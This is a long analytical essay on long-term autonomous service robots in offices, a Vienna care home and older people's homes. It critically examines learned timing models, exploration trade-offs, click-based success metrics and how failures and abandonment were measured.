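A robot that recovers from a blocked doorway can run into the same problem an hour later. To help the robot avoid this, the software recorded how long each trip between two neighbouring points took and whether it succeeded. If a robot gets through on 45 of 50 attempts, the simplest estimate of the route's success rate is 90%. FreMEn, a method for predicting regular patterns in time, adjusted these estimates to the time of day. Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues point out in *Now or later?* that a robot's plans depend on how well it predicts the world.

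The estimates go into a Markov decision process, a model of choices with uncertain results. Each point on the robot's map is a state, each route leading away from it is an action, and each action has probabilities of ending in different states. The chance V(s) of eventually reaching the goal from state s is then

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where a is an available action, s′ a state it might lead to, and P the probability of getting there. The goal itself has a value of 1, and a state from which the robot cannot continue has a value of 0. The software starts with rough values and recalculates them until they stop changing. The result is a policy that tells the robot which route to take from every point, including points it reaches only because something went wrong.

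*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) refined this approach for tasks that may turn out to be impossible. The planner first maximises the chance of completing the whole task, then how much of it the robot can complete, and finally minimises the expected time. In a simulated office, the robot has to visit three rooms, each with a 90% chance that its door is open. The direct route has a 20% risk of leading the robot to a fire exit, where it must not go. The planner chooses a detour, which gives a 72.9% chance (0.9³) of visiting all three rooms. Taking the direct route once would reduce that chance to about 58%.

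This planning works only if a skill that keeps failing eventually reports failure. Lacerda and colleagues let each skill handle its own retries but require them to end at some point, because a robot that tried forever to pass one door would never look for another route.

However, a robot that avoids bad routes can miss improvements to them, because it learns about a route by using it. Suppose a cabinet partly blocks a passage and the robot gets through on only four of ten attempts, so it switches to a detour that works 90% of the time. If someone then removes the cabinet, the passage may be nearly perfect, but the robot's estimate of its success rate stays at 40% because the robot no longer goes there. An estimate that is too low can therefore last indefinitely, whereas the robot corrects one that is too high as it keeps using the route and recording failures.

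The operators lose information too. If failures at a doorway drop to zero, someone may have fixed the door or the robot may have stopped using it, and operators can only tell which by counting attempts. A patrol robot also observes less in corridors it avoids, although it still visits the places assigned for scheduled checks. Occasionally sending it along a poorly rated route, when getting stuck would do little harm, would keep the estimate for that route up to date.

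Hawes and colleagues say that learning made the robots more robust, but they report no comparison with learning switched off. The improvement between 2014 and 2015 does not show whether learning helped, because the software also became more reliable in other ways during that time.

### Learning how people normally move

Bob also learned how people usually moved around the office, so that it could react to unusual movement. During the 2015 deployment it recorded 42,850 trajectories, the paths of people it detected. Most covered only part of a person's route, because the robot's view was often blocked or the person walked out of it. The trajectories Duckworth and colleagues used for training averaged 2.2 m, in a building with a 25 m corridor.

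Exact coordinates are of little use for comparing such fragments, so the software describes each path by its relation to nearby objects. Engineers had marked desks, doors and printers on the map. For each of the five closest objects, the software records whether the person is within one, two, four or eight metres, and whether they are approaching it, moving away or doing neither. A walk to the printer then becomes a short sequence such as "far and approaching, medium and approaching, near and approaching". The software breaks the sequences into small pieces, counts how often each piece occurs, and groups paths with similar counts into clusters.

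Every night, the robot recomputed the clusters while it charged. One cluster matched an employee's regular walk from a desk to the door. During the day, if a new path was too far from the centre of every cluster, the robot approached the person and asked them to swipe their security badge.

To test the effect of more data, Duckworth and colleagues trained the system on the first one to five weeks and tested it on the sixth. Precision is the share of the system's assignments to a cluster that are correct, and recall is the share of a cluster's true members that the system finds. F1 combines the two into a score between 0 and 1.

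| Training data | Trajectories | Clusters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 342 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2 weeks | 511 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 weeks | 707 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 weeks | 811 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 1,016 | 14 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.53, with most of the gain coming with the second week, but precision fell overall. In a related test, random guessing scored 0.08, so the system had learned something. That test held back a different week each time, and F1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. The smaller gains after the second week could therefore be partly due to chance.

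It is also less clear what the score measures. Hawes and colleagues describe it as success in predicting a path's cluster from the first 20% of the path. Duckworth and colleagues present the same numbers as a test of whether the area where the system predicts a person will walk matches the cluster it has assigned. On either description, the "correct" answer is a cluster the system itself created. Nobody recorded where people were going, because that would have meant interrupting them or installing a motion-capture system. A rising F1 therefore shows that the model became more consistent with itself, but not that Bob got better at telling an intruder from an employee. Neither paper reports how many badge requests were false alarms.

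The test also used only a small part of the data, the 1,232 trajectories left after the researchers chose one region of the office and removed paths shorter than a metre. Many of the discarded detections were not people, because the software that looked for legs in the laser readings often detected table and chair legs.

*Efficiently exploring for human robot interaction* (Jovan, Tomy and colleagues, 2022) later showed why such mistakes matter for a robot that learns from its own counts. Suppose a detector divides an hour into 60 one-minute intervals, detects 80% of the people who pass and raises a false alarm in 10% of the empty intervals. If six people pass in separate minutes, it will count about ten (0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 54). In an empty corridor it will still count about six people an hour, so a robot that relied on these counts would keep returning to a corridor that contained only chairs.

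The method estimates the true count from the detector's known error rates, so it needs some data that people have checked. In a series of 15-day runs in a public building, the robot observed 70% more human activities with this method than with one that assumed the counts were correct.

Relearning every night also changes the standard for normal behaviour. If someone started taking an odd path through the office every evening, that path could eventually form its own cluster and stop triggering a badge request.

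### Run lengths compared with the CoBots

Hawes and colleagues compared their robots with the CoBots, which drove 1,006 km. The STRANDS robots drove only 116 km, but their 43 runs lasted 58 hours on average, compared with less than half an hour for a CoBot run. Hawes and colleagues believed that their 28-day run was the longest by any indoor service robot able to do several kinds of task. A CoBot could not have run that long because it had no way to charge itself.

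The two projects' hours aren't directly comparable, because the STRANDS total includes nights and weekends on the dock. As a result, the STRANDS robots covered about 46 metres per recorded hour, compared with almost 800 for the CoBots. The paper gives the STRANDS total as 2,545 hours, but its table adds up to about 2,503, which is the figure that fits the 58-hour average.

Measuring distance per run avoids the problem of idle time. At G4S in 2015, Bob drove about 22 km per run, while the CoBots with their newer software drove 8.13 km between interventions. But a CoBot intervention meant correcting the robot's position, whereas a STRANDS run ended only when the robot failed and couldn't recover or an expert gave help it hadn't requested. The projects also aimed at different records, as Hawes and colleagues point out, and a robot built for long runs will naturally do better on run length.

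### Later office deployments

In 2016 another SCITOS A5, called Betty, began a trial at the Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. Its job was to patrol the offices, check fire doors and desks, count people there outside working hours and greet visitors. Hawes expected it to run for two months without expert input, according to the University of Birmingham's *Betty, the autonomous robot, starts work as trainee office manager*.

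Lacerda and colleagues describe this site as the project's largest, with more than 2,000 m² of floor, 94 points on the route map and four doors that someone had to hold open for the robot. The robot also made deliveries. It asked the sender to put an object in its basket, drove to the recipient and asked them to take it. If nobody responded in time, it brought the object back. It made each request only once because it had other work to do.

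In the project's later years, the robots ran for a combined total of more than eight months. Single deployments lasted up to four months, about the 120 days that the project had promised at the outset. A robot in the Vienna care home covered more than 87 km in 19 weeks, according to *3DOF Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Learned from Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robot Deployment Data* (2017). But a deployment can contain many separate runs, and Lacerda and colleagues do not give the total system lifetime (TSL) for the later deployments, so it is unclear whether any robot ran for four months without an expert's help.

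## An information robot in a Vienna care home

In spring 2016 the STRANDS team ran an information robot at the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a Vienna care home with 350 beds and about 465 employees, where the project had already run robots in 2014 and 2015. Many of the residents have advanced dementia or several serious illnesses. The robot's software decided where and when to offer passers-by a touch screen with news, menus and the weather, and the robot's success depended on whether people chose to use it.

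*The When, Where, and How* (Hanheide, Hebesberger and Krajník, 2017) describes a green, cone-shaped robot 1.76 m tall, with blinking blue eyes and a screen on its back that people in wheelchairs could reach. It stayed on the ground floor, where busy corridors link the offices, the reception hall and the therapy wing. It ran on weekdays from nine to six with no technicians on site. The deployment lasted 63 days, from mid-March to mid-May, and 43 of those days were available for analysis. The other 20 were lost to weekends, public holidays and technical faults, including a broken power board that stopped the robot for two days.

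The robot also guided visitors and joined therapy sessions, but the information service took up more than 90% of its active time. When it had no other task, it drove to one of 14 places, presented its screen and waited ten minutes, or longer if somebody was still using it. People could open the weather forecast, the news, the restaurant menus or a photo album.

The engineers gave the robot only the list of places and let it work out the timetable itself. A timetable written by hand would have required someone who knew the building's routines well, and it would have gone out of date as those routines changed.

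### How FreMEn learns the rhythm of a place

The robot predicted screen use with FreMEn (Frequency Map Enhancement), which the G4S robot used to predict which routes would fail. In *FreMEn*, Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues replace a fixed probability with one that rises and falls over time. The method suits anything with two states. Chronorobotics' *FreMEn*, a web page by the method's developers, gives the examples of a door that is open or closed and a room that is vacant or occupied. In Vienna, the two states were whether or not somebody used the screen, and each place had its own model.

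After each visit the software records a 1 if anyone used the screen and a 0 if not. The mean of these numbers, μ, is the average chance of use at that place. If people used the screen on 8 of 20 visits, μ is 40%.

Next, the software looks for cycles. For a daily cycle, the method is like drawing arrows on a clock face whose hand takes 24 hours to go round. Each successful visit adds an arrow from the centre towards the time of the visit, each unused visit adds an arrow of zero length, and the software averages them all. If successes are equally common at all hours, the arrows cancel out. If most came around noon, the average is a long arrow pointing to noon. Its direction gives the time of the peak and its length gives the strength of the cycle. The software does the same for a weekly cycle and for every other period on a list.

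A robot that made most of its visits at noon would have most of its successes then, even if the chance of use were the same all day. So the software calculates a second average arrow from the times of all visits, successful or not, scales it by μ, and subtracts it from the first. Hanheide and colleagues include this correction to keep the model from overfitting its early data.

The prediction for time t adds the two strongest cycles to the mean:

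p(t) = μ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂)

Here A is the length of a cycle's corrected arrow, φ comes from the arrow's direction, and ω is how fast the cycle repeats. The software sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The team kept two cycles because it expected daily and weekly routines to matter most.

Suppose a place has a mean of 40%, a daily cycle that adds up to 30 percentage points at noon, and a weekly cycle that adds up to 10 points at noon on Wednesday. The prediction is 80% for Wednesday noon and 0% for midnight between Saturday and Sunday, when both cycles are at their lowest and subtract the same amounts.

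The model stores a visit count, the mean and a few numbers for each period rather than the individual visits, so it stays the same size however long the robot runs.

### The trade-off between exploring and exploiting

To maximise its use today, a robot should go wherever its estimates of use are highest. But those estimates improve only if it also visits places where it has less data. In lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Lucas (2024) describes exploitation as maximising expected reward in the near term, and exploration as learning how to find more rewarding choices in the future. In a building where habits change, the robot has to keep exploring, which Santos, Krajník and Duckett (2017) call a never-ending process of gathering data in *Spatio-temporal exploration strategies for long-term autonomy of mobile robots*.

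For the Vienna robot, Hanheide and colleagues combined the two aims in one formula. The utility of visiting a place at a given time is

u = εh(p) + (1 − ε)p

The second term, p, is the predicted chance that somebody will use the screen. The first is the expected information from the visit:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This quantity, called entropy, measures how uncertain the outcome is. It peaks at 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 when the model predicts the outcome with certainty. The setting ε, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight exploration gets.

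Take two hypothetical places, a lift lobby where the model predicts a 90% chance of use and a reading corner where it predicts 50%.

| Place | p | h(p) | u with ε = 0.25 | u with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift lobby | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Reading corner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The lift lobby scores higher when ε is 0.25 (0.25 × 0.47 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.79), but the reading corner scores higher when ε is 0.5. Hanheide and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their value of ε arbitrarily.

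To plan a day, the software divided it into equal slots and calculated u for every place in every slot. It then drew a schedule at random, with high-utility combinations more likely to be chosen, so a place with low utility could still get an occasional visit.

### Why use of the screen rose

The robot offered its screen 1,770 times on the 43 days, and people used it 760 times, or 42.9%. People used the screen most often at the lifts, on 68.2% of visits, perhaps because they had nothing else to do there.

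At the start every estimate was 50%, so the robot visited all the places equally often. As it came to prefer some places, the daily share of offers that people took up rose. A straight line fitted to the daily figures sloped upwards (p = 0.00067), a trend that chance alone would rarely produce. Hanheide and colleagues conclude "with certainty" that the robot gradually increased the use of its service.

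The statistics are evidence of the rise but not of its cause, since the team had no control group. Residents and staff may have needed a few weeks to find out what the screen offered. Eight of the 13 residents who took part in a separate usability test had never used the robot, although the team assumed most people already knew it from earlier years. That test took place during the same deployment, and the researchers showed each participant how to open a screen, which may have created some new users. The number of visitors may also have changed between March and May.

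The logs could partly show whether the robot's choices caused the rise. If they did, the rise should come mainly from more visits to places and times where people were more likely to use it. If people were simply warming to the robot, use should also have risen even at the same place and hour. A better test would be to schedule the robot without the learned models on randomly chosen days, because the season and people's familiarity with the robot would then affect both kinds of day equally.

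There was also a rise during the 2015 deployment, which used the same approach. It had no control group either, and Hawes and colleagues thought the robot's choices had helped partly because of what they saw on site. Two rises make a coincidence less likely, but both could have happened because people got used to the robot.

The scheduling ignored the distance between places, so the robot sometimes spent more time driving than offering its screen. Testing each alternative in the care home would have taken at least four weeks, so the team built a simulation from the learned models and tried more than 50 strategies. The results suggested that combining a more complex utility formula with planning that took distance into account could double the number of potential interactions. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the learned models predicted, so the simulation could not reveal errors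 in those models.

### Errors in the learned model

At least one of the models was obviously wrong, because it predicted that the cafeteria would be busy every few hours through the night. The robot had found four busy periods there, which may have been breakfast, lunch, afternoon tea and dinner. The wave fitted to them repeated every two to three hours. Nothing in the formula stopped it when the cafeteria closed, and there was no data from the night to correct it.

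For other places, the models predicted quiet nights because use was lower in the early morning and late afternoon. Those predictions are much more believable, but they were based on no more night-time data than the cafeteria prediction. Someone who knew nothing about care homes could not have told from the curves which prediction was wrong.

FreMEn assumes that some of the processes behind the changes are periodic (*Warped Hypertime Representations for Long-term Autonomy of Mobile Robots*, 2018). It can do very well when this is true. *Wavelet-based temporal models of human activity for anomaly detection* (2020) compared it with another method on sensor data and found FreMEn slightly more precise in a setting with regular activities. However, FreMEn failed to reproduce the real pattern in a week of data from a motion detector in a lounge.

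The cafeteria error did no harm in 2016 because the robot was not allowed to run at night. If the care home had later extended the robot's hours, it could have spent part of the night in an empty cafeteria until enough visits without users corrected the model. To prevent this, the software could record which hours it has data for and mark predictions for any other hours as guesses.

### When a system chooses its own data

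Gaps caused by the robot's own choices are harder to find than missing nights, which are easy to notice because the timetable caused them. The G4S robot could keep underrating a route because it had stopped using it. The exploration term in Vienna should reduce that risk, but h(p) measures uncertainty about the next visit without accounting for how many visits the estimate is based on.

An estimate of 50% has a standard error of 25 percentage points after four visits and 2.5 after 400. The formula gives both estimates the maximum information score of 1, although another visit would teach the robot far more in the first case. A place with an estimate of 10% gets an information score of only 0.47, even if the estimate comes from a handful of unlucky visits. With ε at 0.5, its utility is 0.28, compared with 0.75 for a place at 50%. Both terms in the utility are lower for the 10% place, so the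 robot favors the other place even when the 10% estimate is the one that most needs checking.

Such bad luck is common when a system tracks many options. Suppose the true chance of use is 50% at all 14 places. The chance that nobody uses the screen on the first three visits to a given place is 12.5%, but the chance that this happens at at least one of the 14 is about 85% (1 − 0.875¹⁴). If the model has no earlier data, its estimate for that place then drops to zero. Because h(0) = 0, the place's utility is also zero, whatever the value of ε.

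The random element in the schedule gives some protection against neglecting a place, as long as every place keeps a small chance of being chosen. People opened screens at every place for which Hanheide and colleagues give counts, so the robot did not rule out any of those places at the start. It may still have visited some of them too rarely for weeks.

A better exploration term would account for the number of visits. Deliberately making some choices at random also helps, and some warehouse robots make a share of their picks that way. *Non-Parametric Modeling of Spatio-Temporal Human Activity Based on Mobile Robot Observations* (2022) presents a model of where people are that compensates for the uneven data a moving robot collects. This can stop a heavily visited corridor from dominating the results, but any estimate for a corridor the robot never enters is still a guess.

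A system can also create false evidence for itself. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) examines robots that steer by comparing the camera's view with stored image features. In one strategy, the robot replaces the worst-scoring features with new ones after each drive. If it misjudges how the current view lines up with the map, it stores the new features in the wrong positions. Because they are all wrong in the same way, these features are consistent with each other and may corrupt that part of the map.

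A single line in a persistent agent's memory could cause the first kind of trouble. If a program fails twice during an outage and the agent notes that the program doesn't work, the agent may stop calling it and never find out that it has recovered.

### What a click measured

The robot counted a visit as successful if anyone opened an information screen. This proxy for useful service was the only signal the models learned from.

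People opened screens 2,513 times at the 13 places other than the charging dock. More than half of those views were of the photo album, a collection of mostly nature pictures that the team had included as entertainment.

| Place | Menus | Weather | News | Photos | Share that were photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 25 | 29 | 21 | 165 | 69% |
| Cafeteria | 48 | 44 | 29 | 110 | 48% |
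| Hairdresser, first position | 37 | 20 | 41 | 69 | 41% |
| All 13 places | 489 | 386 | 330 | 1,308 | 52% |

Clicks per visit were highest near the kindergarten on the site, probably because children enjoyed tapping the screen. By this measure, a child who taps one picture counts as much as a resident who finds out what is for lunch. A robot that learns from it will go where people like to press buttons, whether or not they need information.

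Ethical rules prevented the team from recording individual users, so the logs do not show whether one person opened five screens or five people opened one each. Hanheide and colleagues found that the choice of screen depended on the place (p < 0.001), but their chi-squared test assumes that clicks are independent, and 20 clicks by the same child are not. The difference between places may be real, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it.

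Care staff recruited 13 residents for the usability test, which adds information missing from the logs. The residents were aged 66 to 94, could move around by themselves and had no diagnosis of severe dementia. Eleven had no experience with computers. Each resident tried three tasks while the robot was parked at its dock.

| Task | Time limit | Residents who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the time from the main screen | 30 seconds | 9 of 13 |
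| Find tomorrow's weather | 60 seconds | 8 of 13 |
| Return to the main screen and find the residents' menu | 90 seconds | 2 of 13, one of them with spoken hints |

To see their own menu, residents had to press a second button on the page with the cafeteria's menu. During normal operation, a resident who opened the cafeteria's menu but never reached the residents' menu would have counted as a success. Some participants thought the photo icon would let them take a picture with the robot, so a few of the 1,308 photo views may have come from people looking for a camera that did not exist.

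The measure can also miss real use. The clock was on the main screen, so a resident could read the time without touching anything, and the robot would log the visit as unused. The most common mistake in the test was holding an icon down for too long (11 times). Gisinger (2018), in *Pflegeroboter aus Sicht der Geriatrie*, a chapter on care robots from the perspective of geriatric medicine, explains that an icon did not respond until the person let go. Someone could therefore try to use the robot without registering a click.

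Asking users would not have settled the matter either, because 12 of the 13 residents rated the interface as very or fairly understandable although only two could find their lunch menu. Hanheide and colleagues judge the system usable enough for the long-term results to be valid, though they agree that the interface needed to be simpler. Their judgement is reasonable for a claim about how often people touched the screen, but harder to accept for one about how well the robot informed residents, particularly as the test left out those with severe dementia.

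As one improvement, the team proposed that the robot start each visit with the most likely screen already open, such as the weather. This would also have changed the meaning of a click, because more people might get what they wanted without touching anything. The recorded success rate could then drop while the service improved.

### What staff and therapists noticed

There can be many reasons why nobody clicks on the robot's screen during a visit. *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital* (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017) examines the first trial in 2014 through 12 hours of observation, ten interviews and 70 staff questionnaires. Only 24 of 65 employees had looked through the information on the screen. Among those who had not used the robot, 13 of the 30 who answered were afraid of making a mistake, compared with 3 of 24 users. One interviewee hadn't realised that people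 could use it at all. A robot that learned from clicks would have treated all of this as lack of demand and gone elsewhere, although a sign or a short introduction might have helped more.

The observers also saw interest wear off. People came back to the robot, found the same content as before and left. Of 66 staff, 35 said they would like to share their workplace with a robot and 31 said they would not.

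In physical therapy, people responded to the robot without clicking on anything. In an earlier one-month trial, it accompanied walking groups for people with dementia twice a week, driving ahead and playing music. *Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the therapists thought it improved the group's mood, motivation and cohesion. Participants sang, clapped and danced. One restless woman used the robot as a point of orientation and stayed closer to the group, and the music helped a participant who could no longer speak to take part.

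When the robot got stuck, the therapists found it more of a burden than a help. Some of these stops were real faults, such as a power failure in an onboard computer. Others happened because the navigation software, as designed, made the robot wait for a safe gap in a crowded corridor, and the robot eventually drove on. An engineer reading the logs might not count such a wait as a failure, but it kept a therapist's group of people with dementia standing behind the robot. The robot could also seem threatening when it drove up close to people, even though it did not hit them.

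In 2016 an observer attended ten walking sessions with a total of 12 participants with advanced dementia and noted who pressed the robot's screen and why. *Patterns of Use*, by Hebesberger, Dondrup and colleagues, reports 95 clicks. Of these, 84 followed encouragement from a therapist, and two women made the other 11. The therapists had to prompt participants 130 times to get those 84 clicks, despite large icons and a menu with only two levels. Most participants used the robot only with help, which would not be clear from the click log alone. A robot left alone with the same people would probably get far fewer clicks.

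Gisinger, a geriatrician who worked on the project, describes a similar disagreement between the partners. The engineers were very satisfied because the robots ran for weeks outside the laboratory without technical support. Users and care-sector partners were disappointed because they found many of the functions too clumsy or too slow to be very useful.

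## Care robots with no engineer on site: nursing homes and private flats

When a robot works without an engineer in the building, someone else has to notice when it has a problem, such as a nurse or resident in the same room or a technician reading its data in another city. In Vienna, interviews and observation revealed problems that the click counts missed. A nursing home near Barcelona relied almost entirely on the people in the room to notice problems.

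### A caregiver's unrecorded work in Barcelona

In April 2023 two roboticists installed Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and no hands, in the home's dining hall. The project partners wanted it to give reminders around mealtimes, chat, report the news and weather, and liven up the weekly music session. Thirty residents took part, all of them women and in better health than most.

*Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, 2026) describes the first seven weeks of a planned one-year project. The study used ethnography, which means studying a group by spending time with it. Ramirez-Nethersole visited about two days a week for five hours at a time, roughly 70 hours in all, took notes on what residents, staff and roboticists did, and then looked for recurring themes. The study came to focus on the robot's autonomy, which was not its original topic, because the notes were full of people working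 to keep the robot going.

The evidence covers only one site and the early weeks, so we can't tell from it whether things improved later. It includes no count of breakdowns or staff hours. Staff also expected the ethnographer to help with the robot, so it probably worked better on the two days the ethnographer was there than on the other five. Most residents did not want to be interviewed. They said the robot "had nothing to do with them", or feared saying something ignorant about it. The two who agreed to formal interviews refused to be recorded and reserved the right to delete things from the notes.

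Installation took most of an afternoon. The roboticists mapped the hall, marked seven points for the robot to drive to, and chose a charging spot at the back of the room. The map worked only if tables and chairs stayed where they were. Residents had assigned seats and fixed mealtimes, which happened to help keep the furniture in place.

After that, the roboticists came back only twice. One caregiver did most of the remaining work. She dealt with frequent glitches, remotely programmed lines of dialogue while the robot was talking to residents, encouraged people to try it, and rephrased their questions so that it could respond. When the caregivers were busy with their own jobs, the robot did nothing for long stretches.

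A resident who hears a line the caregiver has just programmed may well think the robot came up with it. The robot's records could give the same impression, because they would show a conversation with a resident and no error.

One morning the caregiver switched the robot on and went to work in another part of the building to see what would happen without her. Within minutes a colleague called her on the walkie-talkie and asked her to come and turn it off "because it had gone mad". The robot was following someone around the room and ignoring commands. A single trial can't give a failure rate, but unlike the ordinary sessions, this one tested the robot without its usual support.

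### How a robot gets abandoned

The robot fell out of use because staff and residents gradually became unsure what to do with it, not because it broke down. It came to spend most of its time switched off at the back of the room, and one resident thought it had been lost.

Residents asked the robot things like "When will I be able to go back home?" and "Can you sing something for me?", and it almost never had an answer. It sometimes treated small talk as a request for medical or emergency help. In the music session, the organiser normally had residents form a circle and held their hands. With the robot there, she had to stand next to it and operate it, so the home took it out of the session.

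Video calls with relatives seemed to suit the robot better, perhaps because nobody else was already doing that job. Hospital staff interviewed for *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction With a Socially Assistive Robot in Pediatric Health Care* also linked acceptance to a concrete, visible task, and most often mentioned helping families find the right room.

When staff abandon a robot, that is a failure, but it can look like progress in an error log. Suppose a robot fails on average once every two hours that it is switched on. If staff use it for eight hours a day, the log records four failures a day. If they lose patience and use it for one hour a day, the log records one failure every two days. Daily failures have fallen by almost 90%, but the robot is no more reliable.

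Uptime is no better if it counts only the hours when the robot is on. The autonomy percentage (A%) would reveal the decline because it is based on the permitted hours. Position data might not, because the charging spot was also at the back of the room, and a robot waiting there for its next task looks much like one that everybody has given up on. Similarly, complaints about a persistent agent can fall because people have stopped giving it work.

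Ramirez-Nethersole concludes that autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement of robot, staff and room, not to the robot. This definition is debatable, since almost any machine depends on people somewhere, but it is a useful guide to what to measure. It suggests counting staff time as part of the robot's running costs, and without that figure nobody can tell whether Temi saved the home any labour.

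A home in Málaga had much more help available, with a technician always nearby. *An User-Centered Evaluation of Two Socially Assistive Robots* (Jerez, Iglesias and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 sessions there over about five months of actual use. The robots had no function for requesting help, mainly because the technician was there. At first nearly all the residents needed hints to use the touchscreen. By the end, 83% of those who finished the study managed without any, which is consistent with five of the six who stayed until the final comparison. This progress is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the residents or the robots would have coped alone.

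### Five years with transport robots in Australia

The Barcelona deployment lasted only seven weeks, so early problems could explain much of what happened there. Macalupu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–robot interactions and experiences of staff and service robots in aged care*, studied 34 staff and ten robots in a regional Australian facility over five years. They focused on robots that carried meals and laundry, a much clearer task than conversation. They observed the work, held focus groups, and interviewed managers, industry leaders and frontline staff.

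Acceptance was still conditional. Even after long exposure, staff did not trust the robots and doubted whether they were reliable or useful in practice. The researchers stress that success requires a supportive environment, robust infrastructure and adequate training. All three depend on the facility at least as much as on the robot's manufacturer.

A facility also loses the benefit of training when trained staff leave. On the page for a wider project at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), the team describes burnout and high staff turnover in aged care. A facility that trains everybody only in the first month will soon have untrained people on shift. The team recommends introducing robots gradually, training staff consistently and involving them from the start. It also found that the robots' social behaviour, which a count of delivered trays doesn't measure, mattered to staff as much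 as their efficiency.

### What "130 weeks" and "20 weeks" mean

Remote monitoring had a larger role in two European projects that put robots in the flats of older people living alone. Descriptions of both studies suggest longer runs than any of the robots completed.

*User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) reports a "130-week long study" from the MoveCare project. The exact figure is 132 weeks, added up across ten flats. Each flat had a robot for 10 to 23 weeks, in two rounds between September 2019 and April 2020.

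*Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment*, by Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, describes a 20-week field study with 20 seniors in the German SYMPARTNER project. Two robots rotated through 20 flats during the first half of 2018. Each person had a robot for about a week, including five full days without a technician on site.

| | MoveCare | SYMPARTNER |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Milan and Badajoz | Erfurt |
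| Flats in the results | 10 | 20 |
| Time in each flat | 10 to 23 weeks | About one week |
| Total distance | 13.9 km | 25.4 km |
| Searches that found the resident | 76% | 78% |

MoveCare's robot, Giraff-X, looked for the resident a few times a day to give a reminder, ask a question that tested memory, or ask them to step onto the scales. The SYMPARTNER robot had morning and evening routines, said goodbye at the door, and suggested activities such as going for a walk.

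Both teams made the flats easier for the robots. MoveCare accepted only homes without pets, rugs or stairs. In Erfurt, the team cleared away low obstacles and removed or fixed down carpets with high edges. A typical flat would probably have caused the robots more trouble.

A one-week trial is long enough to reveal a bad docking station but too short to show much about boredom or abandonment. MoveCare's longer stays are better evidence on those, though its robots were idle 98% of the time. Luperto and colleagues had put most of their effort into navigation and finding people, but most of the critical problems residents reported involved unexpected events during idle time, such as a robot losing contact with its charger or the power or internet failing.

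### Faults in the flats

The ten MoveCare robots lost track of their position 455 times, or about once every 30 metres. The CoBots needed a reset only once every few kilometres, but those counts covered just the cases in which an operator had to step in. The MoveCare rate ranged from once every 12 metres in one flat to once every 54 in another. In one Badajoz flat, the robot got lost 79 times in 1.3 km, mostly in a room with a dining table and several chairs. Docking reset the robot's position estimate, as it did for the STRANDS robots, but the dock was in that room, so the robot had to cross the area where it got lost most often to reach it.

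The system requested 1,539 visits of the three most common kinds. Of these, 1,130 succeeded, 177 failed and 232 did not take place. In about 10% of cases the robot found the resident but failed to approach them, because the person had moved or the robot had got lost or come too close to an obstacle. In 1.5% it never found the resident, and in another 1.5% the conversation failed.

Luperto and colleagues report a success rate of 86%, which falls to 73% if the 232 visits that did not happen are included. They regard a cancelled visit as a good result because the system recognised that the conditions were wrong. That is fair when the resident was out, which accounts for nearly 5% of requests. But about 7% of visits were cancelled because the system was offline, either because the internet had failed or because the resident had switched everything off. An internet failure calls for a new router,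 while switching everything off may be an early sign that the resident is abandoning the system, so it would have been better to count them separately.

The results also leave out four of the 14 people who received a robot. Two had poor internet connections. One dropped out, believing the system did not work, and the other's robot could hardly move for almost the entire period. A 92-year-old man kept the system switched off throughout. In the fourth case, the management of an assisted-living facility turned the robot off when the pandemic began.

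Luperto and colleagues excluded the four because outside factors had spoiled their experience. This makes sense for measuring how well the robots drove, but a care provider deciding whether to buy such robots would want to know that three of the 14 hardly worked or went unused for reasons unrelated to the pandemic.

Three robots also needed replacing after their motor control boards and batteries failed. Each replacement took about two weeks, which left residents without a working robot for about six weeks in total. The 132 weeks do not include this time.

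In Erfurt, the robots were out of operation for 311 of the 3,063 hours they spent in the flats, or about 10%. Most failures came from unsuccessful docking and from hardware problems, including a robot that rolled off its charger because the floor was uneven. In half of the 20 trials, the robot was operational at least 95% of the time, but in one flat the figure was 39%, which accounts for 92 of the lost hours.

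How long an outage lasted depended partly on whether anyone had to touch the robot. Gross and colleagues could restart a crashed program remotely. If the robot got lost and could not reach its charger, the resident had to push it there and turn a key to restart it.

### How the technicians found out

The MoveCare team built a website that showed each robot's position, battery level and current task, along with the state of the sensors in its flat. It stored events and took a snapshot of each installation every 30 minutes. Technicians could replay a past night at up to 20 times normal speed.

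Remote monitoring mainly helped technicians diagnose problems that people on site had already noticed. The website did not check for anomalies automatically. In the incidents that Luperto and colleagues describe in detail, the resident usually noticed something odd and got in touch, and the technicians then used the replay to find the cause.

The worst incident happened in Italy, early in the first round. At midnight a microphone picked up a noise that was misclassified as a call for help. The robot set off to find the resident, who was asleep behind a closed bedroom door, and searched for half an hour. It then got stuck behind a half-closed door and asked aloud for help. The man woke up, cancelled the task and went back to bed. Two hours later the robot, still stuck and with its battery nearly empty, woke him again, and he took it back to its dock. The technicians reconstructed the incident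 the next day, after he contacted them.

The team had designed and tested responses to a false alarm, an unreachable resident and night-time, but had not tested all three together. Before the main study, a robot had carried out 116 tasks in nine days in a Milan flat, about as many as in a normal month, and only three had needed a manual rescue. Such a rare combination was unlikely to come up in nine days.

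Other reports turned out to have quite different causes from the ones residents suspected.

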